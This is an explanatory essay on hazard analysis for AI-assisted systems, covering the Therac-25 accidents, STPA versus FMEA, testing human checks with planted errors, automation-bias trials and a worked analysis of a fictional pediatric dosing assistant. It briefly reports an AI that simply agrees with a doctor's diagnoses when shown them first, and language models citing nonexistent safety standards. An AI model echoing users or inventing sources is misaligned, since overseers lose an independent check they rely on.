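The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled machine that treated cancer with electrons or X-rays. Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, some of them fatal. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, reconstructed the accidents from lawsuits and government files. X-ray mode needed a beam current about 100 times greater than electron mode, and a filter weakened the beam before it reached the patient. If the filter was out of position, the patient could get an enormous dose. The previous model, the Therac-20, had independent hardware to guard against such mistakes, but the Therac-25 relied largely on software.

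Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), the manufacturer of the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine, drew up a fault tree in March 1983. The analysts assumed that testing had reduced programming errors, and they left any remaining ones out of the analysis. They counted computer errors only if faulty hardware or random interference caused them. They assigned a probability of 10⁻¹¹ to "Computer selects wrong energy" and 4 × 10⁻⁹ to "Computer selects wrong mode", but their report justified neither figure. These events were much like those that later injured patients, but the probabilities excluded the programming errors that caused the injuries.

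In March 1986, an experienced operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and pressed return several times to keep the other values. The console showed that the settings were "verified" and the beam was ready. When she started the treatment, the machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54" and "treatment pause", which indicated a low-priority problem. It also displayed a dose of 6 units of radiation out of 202. She pressed "P" to proceed.

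The patient had received perhaps 16,500 to 25,000 rads instead of 180, and he died five months later. A sheet on the machine described Malfunction 54 only as a "dose input 2" error. An AECL technician later testified that this meant the dose was either too high or too low. The low reading was probably wrong because the radiation had overloaded the measuring chambers, and the software did not warn operators when that happened. The operator could not see or hear the patient because the video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken.

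Operators normally proceeded with treatment after a malfunction stopped the machine. A therapist at another clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. Even at ten a day, an operator would see 2,500 harmless stops in a 250-day working year. An operator involved in one of the overdoses testified that she had become insensitive to malfunctions, and that her instructors had described so many safety mechanisms that she thought an overdose was virtually impossible. At a clinic in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, the console displayed "no dose" after a stop, and the operator tried again four times. The patient received an estimated 13,000 to 17,000 rads.

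The operators knew the machine was unreliable, because it often stopped, but they over-trusted it by believing that it always failed safely.

Some of the interface's weaknesses came from requests for convenience. The console originally made operators retype the treatment data they had set by hand in the treatment room, then compared the two. Operators complained that this was slow, so AECL let them copy the values with the return key. After that change, "verified" could mean only that a value matched its own copy. After the Hamilton accident, Canada's radiation regulator asked AECL to make dose-rate malfunctions require a full reset, but the company only reduced the number of times an operator could press "P" from five to three.

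A safety analysis can itself encourage over-trust. AECL could not be sure what had caused the Hamilton accident, but it blamed a switch, redesigned the switch, and told hospitals that the hazard rate had improved by at least five orders of magnitude. When a patient in Yakima, Washington, developed unexplained burns that December, her hospital considered several causes, including a heating pad. Its physicist later wrote that with such an improvement, "we did not believe that there could have been any accelerator malfunction".

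With hindsight, STPA seems well suited to the Therac-25. "Resume treatment" is a control action, and it is plainly unsafe if the patient has already had too much radiation. Asking why an operator might resume anyway leads to the misleading dose display, the unexplained code and the daily false alarms. STPA's question about timing is also relevant, because the error at the Tyler hospital occurred only when someone edited the prescription quickly. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, discovered this by working with the operator to reproduce the error. AECL's engineer could not reproduce it until Hager explained that he had to type fast.

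But this comparison relies on hindsight. A fault tree could have included the same causes if AECL's analysts had not excluded programming errors, and analysts who made the same assumption could have missed those causes using STPA. Leveson also created STPA, so her account of the accidents naturally emphasizes the problems STPA is designed to find. The accidents are stronger evidence that hazard analysis should include software than that any particular method is better.

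Leveson and Turner note that the Therac-25 accidents involved coding errors, whereas most computer-related accidents have involved omissions and other errors in the software's requirements. This makes the Therac-25 a favourable case for the older methods, which look for broken parts. If the code does exactly what its specification asks, an analyst who relies only on those methods has even less chance of finding the problem.

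### Whole systems or lists of parts

Leveson's view that safety is a property of the whole system leads to an objection to listing critical components at all. Readers may infer from such a list that the other components are safe, and that fixing the listed ones one by one will make the system safe.

Dobbe applies this view to AI, with predictive policing as an example. Developers can adjust a model until its predictions pass a statistical test of fairness. If police officers then use those predictions without changing their habits, they will still make more arrests in neighbourhoods they already over-police. The arrests become new training data, and the bias returns. Inspecting the model alone would not reveal this loop. Rismani and colleagues give a medical example, in which an alarm passes its accuracy audit but a clinician over-trusts or misreads it.

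The Therac-20, which had the same software error as the Therac-25, also supports the objection. At the University of Chicago, the machine blew fuses whenever a new class of students started using it, because they edited prescriptions in unusual ways. Separate circuits kept the beam off, so no patient was hurt. The same faulty routine was lethal in the Therac-25, so no rating of the routine by itself could have been right for both machines.

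A team still has to decide what to work on. The boiler assistant has eight components, which form 28 pairs and 56 groups of three, so the team cannot study every combination. Once it finds a dangerous combination, it has to change one or more specific components. An STPA requirement such as "the engineer must know which edition the answer came from" has no effect until someone changes retrieval to pass on the date and the screen to display it.

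According to *Safety analysis of the Therac-25*, AECL did a second safety analysis after the accidents, using an FMEA to identify the most serious software hazards. It then hired a consultant to inspect the four functions behind them: beam scanning, energy selection, beam shut-off and dose calibration. The code for scanning and energy selection was too complex for the consultant to gain much confidence in it in the time available, so AECL added interlocks that protected the whole system without depending on the computer.

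The same analysis also shows how the method can go wrong. AECL's fault trees assumed that every kind of software error occurred at the same rate, 10⁻⁴ per hour. The page compares this to assuming the same rate for every type of car failure. It also questions the final report's description of part of such complicated code as "straightforward". If the assumed rates or the inspector's confidence had been wrong, effort would have gone to the wrong parts of the system.

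The objection seems right about the order of work but not about the list itself. AECL's first analysis in effect assigned no effort to programming errors because AECL had decided in advance that they did not matter. A team that ranks components before studying how they interact can make the same mistake. If the team instead starts with a hazard and traces the interactions, the list records where to act. It should include connections as well as parts. For the boiler assistant, "edition date passes from retrieval to screen" should have its own line and a named person responsible for it, because otherwise the retrieval team and the screen team may each assume that the other has dealt with it.

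### Adapting the methods to AI

Rismani and colleagues tested whether STPA works for AI by applying it to three systems:

- A hospital in the Netherlands is developing a statistical model to warn of sepsis in premature babies. The researchers met its developers and used a published paper.
- Researchers in Canada are developing a program that learns how much insulin to give each patient with diabetes. The lead author met two researchers every month for eight months.
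- Artists use text-to-image models to plan videos. Here the team interviewed eight people and held a workshop with 15 participants, who between them included model developers and artists.

The lead author did the analysis herself, using information from the participants, then checked the hazards against published research and with experts. The co-authors reviewed the results. For text-to-image models, she found 22 unsafe control actions in preparing the training data, 16 in combining the model with its filters and 9 in an artist's use of the product. Many in the first two groups came from poor coordination, such as one team sending its safety requirements after another had already built the filter.

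The researchers kept the four steps of STPA and published their changes as a guideline called PHASE. It covers losses beyond physical harm, such as lost privacy, and allows a component to be a controller in one situation and controlled in another. It also adds a type of loss scenario in which retraining or an update changes a model but the safeguards are not adapted to the change. An example would be a boiler assistant whose new model makes fewer obvious errors but more plausible ones, while engineers still check it the old way.

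The main obstacle to wider use of STPA is the effort it requires. In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) point out that it takes a lot of time and that most software developers have no training in it. They propose that a language model do much of the work while people make the important judgements. OpenAI's GPT-4o helped them identify 20 groups of stakeholders, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards for an application that recommends walking trails. Analysing all the losses took a few minutes and cost less than two dollars.

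With human supervision, the model then merged the 1,159 hazards into 50, so the original count is a poor measure of how much it had found. The PHASE guideline, by contrast, recommends at most ten losses and starting with two to six hazards. Hong and colleagues report hazards that they would not otherwise have anticipated, including recommending trails in dangerous conditions. But they designed controls for only three of the 50, as illustrations: poor personalisation, a missing monitoring dashboard and no way for users to withdraw consent. This shows that a long list of hazards still needs to be ranked by severity.

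In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) applied STPA to systems in which a language model helps with safety analysis. The hazards include citing a safety standard that does not exist, writing a requirement too vague to test, and emailing a report before anyone has resolved its errors. From the hazards they found, they derived 29 rules, 21 for the content of an analysis and 8 for the software around the model, such as keeping a record of every request.

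For each control action, the tool creates a blank entry for each of the four types of unsafe control action, so it does not rely on the model to list them all. The model must either fill in each entry or explain why it does not apply. This prevents obvious gaps, but a completed entry can still be wrong, and a control action that the model left out of the diagram gets no entries.

When the tool analysed its own design, a pair of strong models recovered 18 of the 21 content rules and all 8 of the other rules. A weaker pair recovered 12 of the content rules and 3 of the others. In a separate test on 20 difficult prompts, adding the content rules to the model's instructions raised its average safety score from 1.03 to 1.85, but general instructions to be helpful, harmless and honest had no such effect. These results suggest that both the model and its instructions matter. However, nobody compared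 the tool's output with real accidents or an expert's analysis, so the results do not show that it finds the hazards that lead to accidents.

### Whether analysts agree or find more hazards

There is little evidence on whether different analysts would reach the same results with these methods. Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that an analyst's values and assumptions affect the outcome, and they recommend that several people do the analysis and compare their lists. They tried the guideline out with graduate students and used the results to improve it, but they did not measure how well different analysts' lists would match.

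Tetteh and colleagues compared analyses by different language models and found that agreement is difficult to measure. Their first method compared the labels on each item, so it counted models as disagreeing completely when they used different names for the same controller. A later method, which counted shared words, still gave agreement scores 43 to 61 percentage points lower than a method that compared meanings. Agreement between models is also weak evidence that they are correct, since they may overlook the same things.

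The evidence that STPA finds more hazards than FMEA is also thin. *Beyond the ML Model* (2023) applied both to text-to-image models, using workshops with artists, interviews with developers and published research. Rismani and colleagues, summarising their own comparison of the two methods on such models, say STPA was more structured and took better account of context, such as how a company organises its work. This is plausible, because STPA requires analysts to diagram the organisation. But in *Beyond the ML Model* the researchers did both analyses themselves, and they note that company experts with in-depth knowledge of a system normally do this work. They may also have carried ideas from one analysis into the other.

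A better test would randomly assign teams to FMEA or STPA, give them the same application and the same number of days, and compare their lists with the problems that later occurred. Until someone does this, a company has little reason to replace a good FMEA with an STPA. It could instead add an STPA of the few actions that matter most, such as accepting a pressure setting.

A company can also estimate how many hazards its analysts have missed. Suppose two people analyse the boiler assistant separately and each finds 20 hazards, 12 of which are the same. Together they have found 28. If they worked independently and every hazard was equally easy to find, the total would be 20 × 20 ÷ 12 ≈ 33, leaving about five that neither found. The true number is probably higher, because analysts often overlook the same hazards, such as a screen that works perfectly and looks convincing.

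## Testing and redesigning components that depend on human checking

Hazard worksheets often contain an entry such as "the engineer will notice", which teams use to justify a lower rating for the model or another component. The entry is a prediction about how people will behave, so a team should rely on it only if tests show that people doing that job catch that kind of error. Until then, it is safer to rate the other components as if the check caught nothing.

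This rule requires less testing than it may seem to, because a team has to test only the checks it wants to count as safeguards. The team doesn't need an experiment to know that a heating engineer will reject a pressure of 1,200 millibars. It does need to test predictions about whether people will catch plausible errors, under conditions closer to real work than those in Boeing's simulation of MCAS.

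### Planting errors

A team can plant errors, as researchers did in the trials of radiologists and physicians, and count how many its users stop. *Artificial Intelligence Guardrails for Human Use*, a policy statement from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, recommends testing safety-critical AI with representative users in realistic conditions. The society wants developers to demonstrate that operators can detect poor AI performance and take over in time, even when they are inattentive or distracted by other tasks.

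For the boiler assistant, the participants should be practising heating engineers, not the developers who built it. They could service boilers on a training rig, with as many jobs and customer phone calls as on a normal day. No planted error should reach a customer's boiler. The testers should get the engineers' consent beforehand and tell them afterwards which answers were wrong.

The errors should resemble the ones the system makes, so the best source is its own logs. If a team has no logs yet, it can start from known types of mistake. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested how well people review an AI's plan for a writing task. They planted a missing step, a wrong step or steps in the wrong order, each of which an AI could plausibly produce by misreading the request.

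Deciding how often errors should appear is harder. In the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 12 of the last 40 suggestions were wrong, and people who see that many errors may become more suspicious than they would be at work. At a realistic error rate of 2%, a team needs about 1,500 answers to get 30 errors. Fifty engineers could check 30 answers each, but many of them would never see an error. A compromise that needs fewer answers is to begin with a long run of correct ones and then plant errors more often, though the measured catch rate may still be higher than it would be at work.

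The team should report the results by severity. Here is an invented example:

| Worst effect of the error | Errors planted | Errors caught | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death or serious injury | 40 | 22 | 55% |
| Damage to the boiler | 40 | 30 | 75% |
| Wasted time or money | 120 | 114 | 95% |
| All errors | 200 | 166 | 83% |

Engineers catch only 55% of the errors that could kill someone. The team should use that figure, not the higher overall rate, when it rates the answers about pressure.

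As with the tests of drivers, a small sample can't support a high catch rate. To claim with 95% confidence that engineers catch at least 90% of errors of that type, a team needs 29 planted errors and no misses (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.05). If engineers miss one, the team needs 46 in total. These errors should go to many different engineers, because one very careful person could catch all 29.

The test should also record how many correct answers people reject and how they go about the task. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises a study in which 77 people did three tasks with a language model that gave them plausible misinformation. Those who over-relied on it often pasted in whole paragraphs, did not read the task carefully at the start, and accepted false statements even after hesitating. An engineer who hesitates before accepting a wrong setting probably needs an easier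 way to check it, but one who accepts it immediately needs a reason to doubt it.

### The Ohio State study

A large experiment shows why testing the AI and its users separately isn't enough. Morey, Rayo and Woods published it in npj Digital Medicine in June 2025 and describe it in *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025). At Ohio State University, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten historical intensive-care cases. They saw the patients' vital signs and laboratory results and rated their concern about each patient. A good score required high concern for emergency patients and low concern for the others.

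The participants worked without AI, with an AI prediction of how likely the patient was to need emergency care, with AI annotations that pointed out relevant data, or with both the prediction and the annotations. The predictions ranged from very accurate to badly misleading. Compared with working without AI, participants did 53% to 67% better when the predictions were most accurate and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. A fall of more than 100% presumably means that they worried more about the stable patients than about the ones in danger.

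According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), the AI's prediction appeared as a solid red bar and outweighed everything else on the screen. Adding annotations made no significant difference, even when the annotated data did not support the prediction. The study did not compare the red bar with a less prominent design, so it's unclear how much the bar contributed to this effect.

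The algorithm's misleading predictions led nurses to misjudge cases that they handled easily without AI. An analyst who had tested the nurses and the algorithm separately might have missed this problem, expecting each to make up for the other's mistakes. Follow-up analyses by Morey and colleagues suggest that the nurses could not reliably tell right predictions from wrong ones, and that the AI changed how they thought about the patient. The researchers do not think laziness was the cause.

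The researchers conclude that organisations should test people and AI together, and look separately at cases where the AI performs well, moderately and badly. An average can hide the worst cases. Suppose an AI is right about 95% of patients, where it improves performance by 60%, and badly wrong about the other 5%, where it reduces performance by 110%. The average is still an improvement of more than 50%. For the boiler assistant, a moderately bad answer might give the right pressure but leave out the instruction to check which burner is fitted. A test that used only perfect and dangerous answers would not show how engineers respond to an answer like this.

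Nearly all the study's participants were students, and they read ten cases on a screen, whereas a nurse on a ward can also look at the patient. The researchers also developed the test method they recommend, Joint Activity Testing, which they admit is slow and expensive and requires expertise. But their main recommendation does not depend on the exact percentages. If an AI's answer changes how a person judges a case, testing the person without the AI will not show how well they catch its errors.

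Morey and colleagues also warn against fixing only the failures found in a test, because no test covers every situation. A team that plants outdated settings and then adds an edition date to the screen should plant a different kind of error in the next round. Ohio State University reports a related design principle from the same laboratory: a machine should show people how it fails to match the actual situation, even when it cannot detect the mismatch, as the edition date on the boiler assistant's screen does.

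### Critical tasks and use-related risk analysis

Medical device makers use an established method, use-related risk analysis, to decide which human actions to test. They list every task a user performs with the device, the mistakes a user could make in each, and the harm that could follow. The FDA's 2016 guidance on human factors defines a critical task as one that would or could cause serious harm if the user did it wrongly or not at all. Makers select critical tasks by how severe the harm could be rather than how likely a mistake is, because that likelihood is very hard to estimate in advance.

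Part of such an analysis for the boiler assistant might look like this:

| Task | Possible mistake | Worst harm | Critical? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the boiler from a menu | Picks a similar model | Death | Yes |
| Notice that a setting is wrong | Accepts it | Death | Yes |
| Read the gauge after adjusting the valve | Skips the reading | Death | Yes |
| Send the invoice | Sends it to the wrong customer | Embarrassment | No |

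The user's second task, noticing when the product is wrong, is easy to forget because no instruction manual mentions it. Analysts traditionally examine how a person might misuse a device that works. For an AI system, they also need to examine how a person who follows every instruction might accept a bad answer.

The maker then watches people from each group of intended users use the finished design to perform the critical tasks without help. Observers record mistakes and near misses, and afterwards ask the participants what happened, because different causes need different remedies. For example, an engineer who accepted an outdated setting may not have seen the edition date, may have seen it without realising that a newer edition existed, or may have known about the newer edition but been in a hurry.

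The FDA recommends at least 15 participants from each user group, which is enough to discover common problems but not to measure a catch rate. A mistake that 10% of users make will appear at least once among 15 people about 79% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁵), and one that 5% make, about 54% of the time. A company that wants to lower a component's rating because of a human check will usually need more planted errors than such a test contains.

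A satisfaction survey measures only whether users like a product and feel confident using it, which is a poor guide to the errors they miss. Ghosh and colleagues compared two kinds of question that people had to answer before reviewing an AI's draft. Users thought "what if" questions were more helpful than questions about the plan's assumptions, but the "what if" group accepted the most errors, so a company that chose between the designs by survey would have picked the worse one.

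### Making people think before they accept

A cognitive forcing function is a design that makes users think before they can proceed. In the best-known study, by Buçinca and colleagues in 2021, the designs made people give their own answer before seeing the AI's advice, wait for the advice, or ask for it. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with ordinary explanations, but people disliked the ones that worked best. The study predates chatbots based on large language models.

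In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) tested newer designs with 400 people and advice from GPT-4o. Participants solved logic puzzles from a law-school entrance test and estimated the number of beans in a jar. They answered first, then saw the advice and answered again. One group saw plain advice, another saw the same advice with a reminder to verify it, a third saw it with uncertain words highlighted in red or pink, and a fourth saw the reasoning without the final answer. The table covers only cases where the advice differed from the person's first answer. In the bean task, any movement towards the advice counts as using it.

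| Design | Puzzles: good advice used | Puzzles: bad advice rejected | Beans: good advice used | Beans: bad advice rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 44% | 91% | 15% |
| Reminder to verify | 71% | 56% | 91% | 22% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% | 93% | 23% |
| Final answer left out | 58% | 63% | 67% | 43% |

Leaving out the final answer helped people reject bad advice in both tasks, but in the bean task it also cut the use of good advice from 91% to 67%, a statistically significant loss. Good and bad advice were about equally common in the experiment. If people rejected advice at the same rates with an assistant that was wrong only 2% of the time, they would reject about 42 extra pieces of good advice for each extra piece of bad advice. This might be worthwhile for gas pressures if a rejection led only to a phone call to the manufacturer, but it clearly wouldn't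 be for invoices.

On the puzzles, the reminder was the only design that significantly improved the balance between using good advice and following bad advice, but it had no significant effect on that balance in the bean task. Each person answered only four questions, and Bo and colleagues expect users to stop noticing a fixed reminder over time. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* also lists a randomised trial in which, according to its title, "ChatGPT can make mistakes" warnings fail. A reminder takes almost no effort to add, but a team shouldn't lower a rating because of one without testing it over a long period.

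Everyone in this experiment answered first, so it could not measure the effect of that order. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, compared both orders with 70 doctors and a customised version of GPT-4. Doctors scored 75% with conventional resources, 82% when they answered before seeing the AI's analysis and 85% when they saw the analysis first. The difference between the last two was not significant overall, but doctors who saw the analysis first scored 8.9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps.

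This result is a reason not to assume that having the user answer first is always better. The AI scored 87% by itself, so doctors had a lot to gain by following it, and the researchers did not plant errors. The trial therefore shows a possible drawback of the design without testing its main benefit. The AI could also see the doctor's answer when the doctor went first. In a sample of cases, its list contained all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. An assistant used as a second opinion should finish its answer before it receives the user's, or it may simply agree.

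Recent evidence on delaying advice is scarcer. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) lists delay as a known strategy but does not test it. A delay gives people time to think, although they may not use it that way. Adding 30 seconds to each of the boiler assistant's 10,000 answers would add about 83 hours of waiting a year for engineers. It would make more sense to delay only advice on dangerous settings, and never an instruction to shut off the gas.

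### Giving people something to check

Other redesigns make checking easier instead of slowing people down. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend showing the exact passages behind an answer, separating evidence from inference, and pointing out when sources conflict. An engineer can check a setting against one row of a table much faster than against a 90-page manual.

In a small study by Kim and colleagues, people thought aloud while using ChatGPT, and sources helped participants catch wrong answers. One participant asked how many grains of rice would be on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled on each square. ChatGPT assumed the wrong board size, and the participant at first believed its answer but corrected it after checking the sources. Participants gave a right answer despite a wrong one from ChatGPT 11 times, and had checked sources in 7 of those cases. But in 4 of the 30 cases where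 they checked sources, they still ended up agreeing with a wrong answer. *Is That Clear?* (2026) notes that, in Kim and colleagues' research, sources could also make people less willing to ask follow-up questions.

Stating uncertainty works best if it is based on something other than the model's own tone. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, one group of physicians saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a traffic light based on the average rating from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than physicians who saw only the recommendations (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial can't show which of the two signals helped. A green light could also make matters worse if the other models share the error, so a test should include wrong answers that get a green light.

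Asking users to write a reason before they accept an answer has weaker support. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend a field in which operators justify the decision in their own words. In the closest trial, by Ghosh and colleagues, 214 people reviewed five AI plans and drafts, three of which contained an error. People who first answered questions about the plan's assumptions over-relied least, and their mental workload did not rise. But the difference was statistically significant only when they were compared with people who answered "what if" questions, not with people who answered no questions. Answering both sets was no better. The trial also used short prepared questions rather than a blank field. A blank field might make people think harder, or they might soon just enter "checked, OK".

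### Approval by habit

Many AI agents, programs that take actions such as editing files or sending emails, ask the user to approve each action. There is good reason to doubt that these human checks catch much. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) reports that only 3 of 16 users in a study read such prompts carefully, and 13 chose "Always Allow" just to get rid of them. In interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review when short of time. Users may therefore click "Always Allow" more because they are tired of the prompts than because they trust the agent.

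The number of prompts is part of the problem. Suppose a programmer gets 200 requests a day and one in 10,000 is dangerous. A dangerous one will arrive about every 50 working days, and it will look much like the thousands of harmless ones before it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of those, the actions were approved automatically, a setting some users turn on to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31 of the 105, the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run a program called "setup.py" looks routine but does not show what the program will do.

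A company can't judge an approval prompt by its approval rate. If users approve 99.9% of requests, the agent may be very safe, or the users may have stopped reading. The company could find out which by mixing in a simulated harmful request that does nothing if approved. If most users approve it, the safety analysis should not count the prompt as a safeguard.

Fewer and better prompts may help. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends showing whether an action can be undone and saving the strongest warnings for those that can't. In the *Options, Not Clicks* study, a redesigned system let people set limits on a permission, and they granted limited permissions 3.5 times as often as with ordinary prompts. The system also let them write rules, such as never sending a tax form to anyone else, which the software then enforced. Users can then decide once, with some thought, what the agent must never do,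 instead of having to spot one bad request in thousands.

### When an automatic limit is safer

An automatic limit blocks a dangerous action even when no one is paying attention. HFES recommends that any AI system that could cause harm return to a safe state when it fails, and that no system require operators to exceed human limits. The boiler assistant's software could look up the maker's maximum pressure for the selected boiler and display no value above it.

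Suppose, with invented figures, that 150 of 200 wrong settings are above that maximum and 50 are too low. Engineers catch half of each, so they catch 75 of the high settings. The limit blocks 147 of the high settings but none of the low ones. The company should therefore rely on the limit rather than the engineer to stop high pressures, and keep the engineer's check for errors that the limit can't detect. If engineers could override the limit with one click, much of this protection would be lost, as it was when Therac-25 operators could press "P" to proceed.

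Keeping both checks is usually safest, even if engineers become less careful once they know about the limit. In this example, they would catch 25 of the 50 low settings if they stayed careful and none if they stopped checking, but the limit would still block the high ones. Removing the human check improves safety only if the check does harm, as can happen when people reject many correct answers or when a required approval delays an urgent action such as closing a gas valve. Removing it can also give a more honest picture of the system's safety. At a National Academies' workshop, *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), the engineer Missy Cummings described people who could oversee self-driving vehicles but could not intervene to prevent a crash. Counting them as a safeguard would have made the vehicles look safer without making them safer.

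Limits work only for hazards that someone can express as a rule. A program can compare 17 millibars with a maximum of 14, but there is no similar rule for checking whether an engineer has diagnosed the right fault. Kasneci and Kasneci suggest automating low-risk actions, asking for human confirmation of medium-risk ones and requiring independent verification of high-risk ones. If an action is high-risk and no independent check exists, it may be sensible to stop using AI for it.

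An automatic limit also becomes a safety-critical component. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) makes this point about sandboxes, which are closed-off areas where an agent can act without approval. They contain the damage only if someone has configured them correctly. Similarly, if the engineer using the boiler assistant picks the wrong boiler from the menu, the software will look up the wrong setting and compare it with the wrong maximum, so the setting will appear to be within the limit. A team should plant that error too. A relief valve on the boiler would still protect the householder, because it responds to the actual pressure regardless of which boiler the engineer picked.

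## A worked analysis of a medication assistant

An engineer who picks the wrong boiler gets both a wrong setting and a wrong limit. A similar problem can arise in a hospital when someone enters a child's weight in the wrong unit, because the dose and the checks on it both depend on that weight. The assistant analysed here suggests drug doses for children at an American hospital. The assistant, the hospital and their figures are fictional, but the studies and incidents are real. The analysis has seven steps:

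1. Set the boundary of the system.
2. Name the harms and the hazards that could lead to them.
3. Trace each hazard back through the components.
4. Rate the severity of the harm and each component's degree of control.
5. Ask whether the user could see each error.
6. Rank the components.
7. Record the assumption behind each rating.

### Boundary, harms and causes

A doctor in the emergency department chooses a drug, and the assistant suggests how much to give. It has ten components:

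- The record import copies the child's age, diagnosis, test results and latest weight from the hospital's records.
- The text entry box lets the doctor type anything that is missing, such as the weight of a child who has just arrived.
- Drug-reference retrieval finds the drug's entry in the hospital's reference book.
- The language model reads the entry and picks the dose per kilogram for the child's age and illness.
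- The dose calculator, an ordinary program, multiplies that figure by the weight.
- The warning filter compares the result with a table of limits.
- The answer panel shows the dose to the doctor.
- The "add to order" button copies the dose into an order form, which the doctor signs.
- In the pharmacist review, a pharmacist approves the order with the help of another supplier's software, which recalculates the dose and has its own limits.
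- The log keeps a record for later investigations.

The hospital draws the boundary around everything it has some control over, including its doctors, nurses, pharmacists and scales. Scales are easy to forget. *Update on Medication Errors Associated with Incorrect Patient Weights* (Bailey, Gaunt and Grissinger, 2016) describes a nurse who weighed a patient twice and got the same wrong weight both times because the scale was off by 10 kilograms. Parents are outside the boundary because the hospital cannot require them to check a dose.

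The harms are a child's death or injury from too much of a drug, too little, or a delayed dose. The hospital excludes wasted money and lost privacy, and records this exclusion. The hazards are that the assistant suggests a dose above the child's safe range or too low to work, or gives no answer when treatment is urgent. Low doses need their own entry because people tend to think of dosing errors as overdoses. In the 1,291 reports of weight-related errors that Bailey and colleagues reviewed, the recorded weight was too high in 23.8% and too low in 14.9%. One patient who weighed 108 kilograms got too little blood thinner because someone had entered the weight into the pump as 1.08.

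The hospital works backwards from the overdose hazard to its causes, then uses an FMEA and an STPA to look for causes it has missed. A dose can be too high because the weight, the dose per kilogram or the multiplication is wrong. For each cause, the hospital asks which later component would stop the error. The filter and the pharmacy's software could both detect a multiplication error that made the dose too high, but neither would detect a wrong weight, because both use that weight. Two of NASA's questions for analysts would expose this problem: whether the safety controls are "truly independent", and whether a common cause could affect them.

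The delay hazard has different causes, such as a frozen panel or a warning that the doctor cannot dismiss. Because of this hazard, doctors must always be able to order a drug without the assistant.

### Forty pounds entered as 40 kilograms

A mother tells the doctor that her five-year-old weighs 40 pounds, which is about 18 kilograms. The doctor types "40" into the weight box, and the box stores it as 40 kilograms. The dose of the drug is 15 mg for each kilogram:

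- Correct dose: 40 ÷ 2.205 ≈ 18.1 kg, and 18.1 × 15 ≈ 272 mg
- Suggested dose: 40 × 15 = 600 mg

The child is now due to get 2.2 times the correct dose. Retrieval finds the right entry, the model picks the right figure of 15 mg/kg, and the calculator correctly multiplies it by 40 kg. The filter divides 600 mg by 40 kg, gets 15 mg/kg and passes the dose, which is also well below its single-dose limit of 1,000 mg. The panel shows "600 mg" in bold with a "verified" tick, and the doctor adds it to the order. The pharmacy's software repeats the calculation with the same weight and gets the same answer. The pharmacist, who is in another part of the building and has never seen the child, approves it. The log records a weight of 40 kg, so an investigator who read it would find nothing unusual.

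After the typing mistake, every component did what its specification required.

Lowering the filter's ceiling to 500 mg would have stopped this dose, but it would not protect smaller children. If a one-year-old's weight of 20 pounds were entered as 20 kilograms, the child would get 300 mg instead of 136 mg. The error is proportionally just as large, but the dose is still far below the ceiling.

### Rating and ranking the components

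The worst credible harm is death, because the assistant covers drugs that can stop a child's breathing. In one of the Pennsylvania reports, staff recorded a patient's weight of 55.7 pounds as 55.7 kilograms. The patient received 1,100 mg of phenobarbital, a sedative used for seizures, instead of 505 mg, became difficult to rouse and needed a breathing tube. Every component except the log could contribute to an overdose like this, so severity is little help in ranking them.

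Ranking components by their degree of control is more useful. For each component, the hospital takes the serious error that is hardest to notice and counts the automatic checks that would still stop it. It doesn't count checks by doctors and pharmacists until it has tested them. When counts are equal, a component ranks higher if the doctor is less likely to see its error, or if the error also defeats other safeguards.

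| Rank | Component | Serious error | Automatic checks left | Would the doctor see it? | Assumption behind the rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Text entry | Stores pounds as kilograms | 0 | No, the panel shows no weight | The box does not compare weight with age |
| 2 | Answer panel | Shows a wrong dose as "verified" | 0 | No, 600 mg is an ordinary dose | Doctors seldom open the record to check |
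| 3 | Warning filter | Gives no warning about a wrong weight | 0 | No, silence looks like approval | It has no separate source for the weight |
| 4 | Language model | Picks the dose for a different illness | 0 | Sometimes, if the doctor knows the usual dose | The limits allow the highest dose for any illness |
| 5 | Pharmacist review | Approves a dose based on a wrong weight | 0 | No, the doctor has moved on | The pharmacist has only the recorded weight |
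| 6 | Record import | Brings in an old weight | 1 | No | The record system rejects weights that do not fit the child's age |
| 7 | Drug-reference retrieval | Returns an old entry with a higher dose | 1 | Sometimes | The pharmacy's limits are up to date |
| 8 | "Add to order" button | Copies the dose with an extra zero | 1 | Usually, on the order form | The doctor reads the form before signing |
| 9 | Dose calculator | Multiplies wrongly and gives too high a dose | 2 | Sometimes | The filter and the pharmacy's software work independently of it |
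| 10 | Log | Loses an entry | Not applicable | No | Nobody uses it to see when a child last had a dose |

The order within the top five is a judgement call, and another team might put the model first, but the gap between the text entry box and the calculator is easier to defend.

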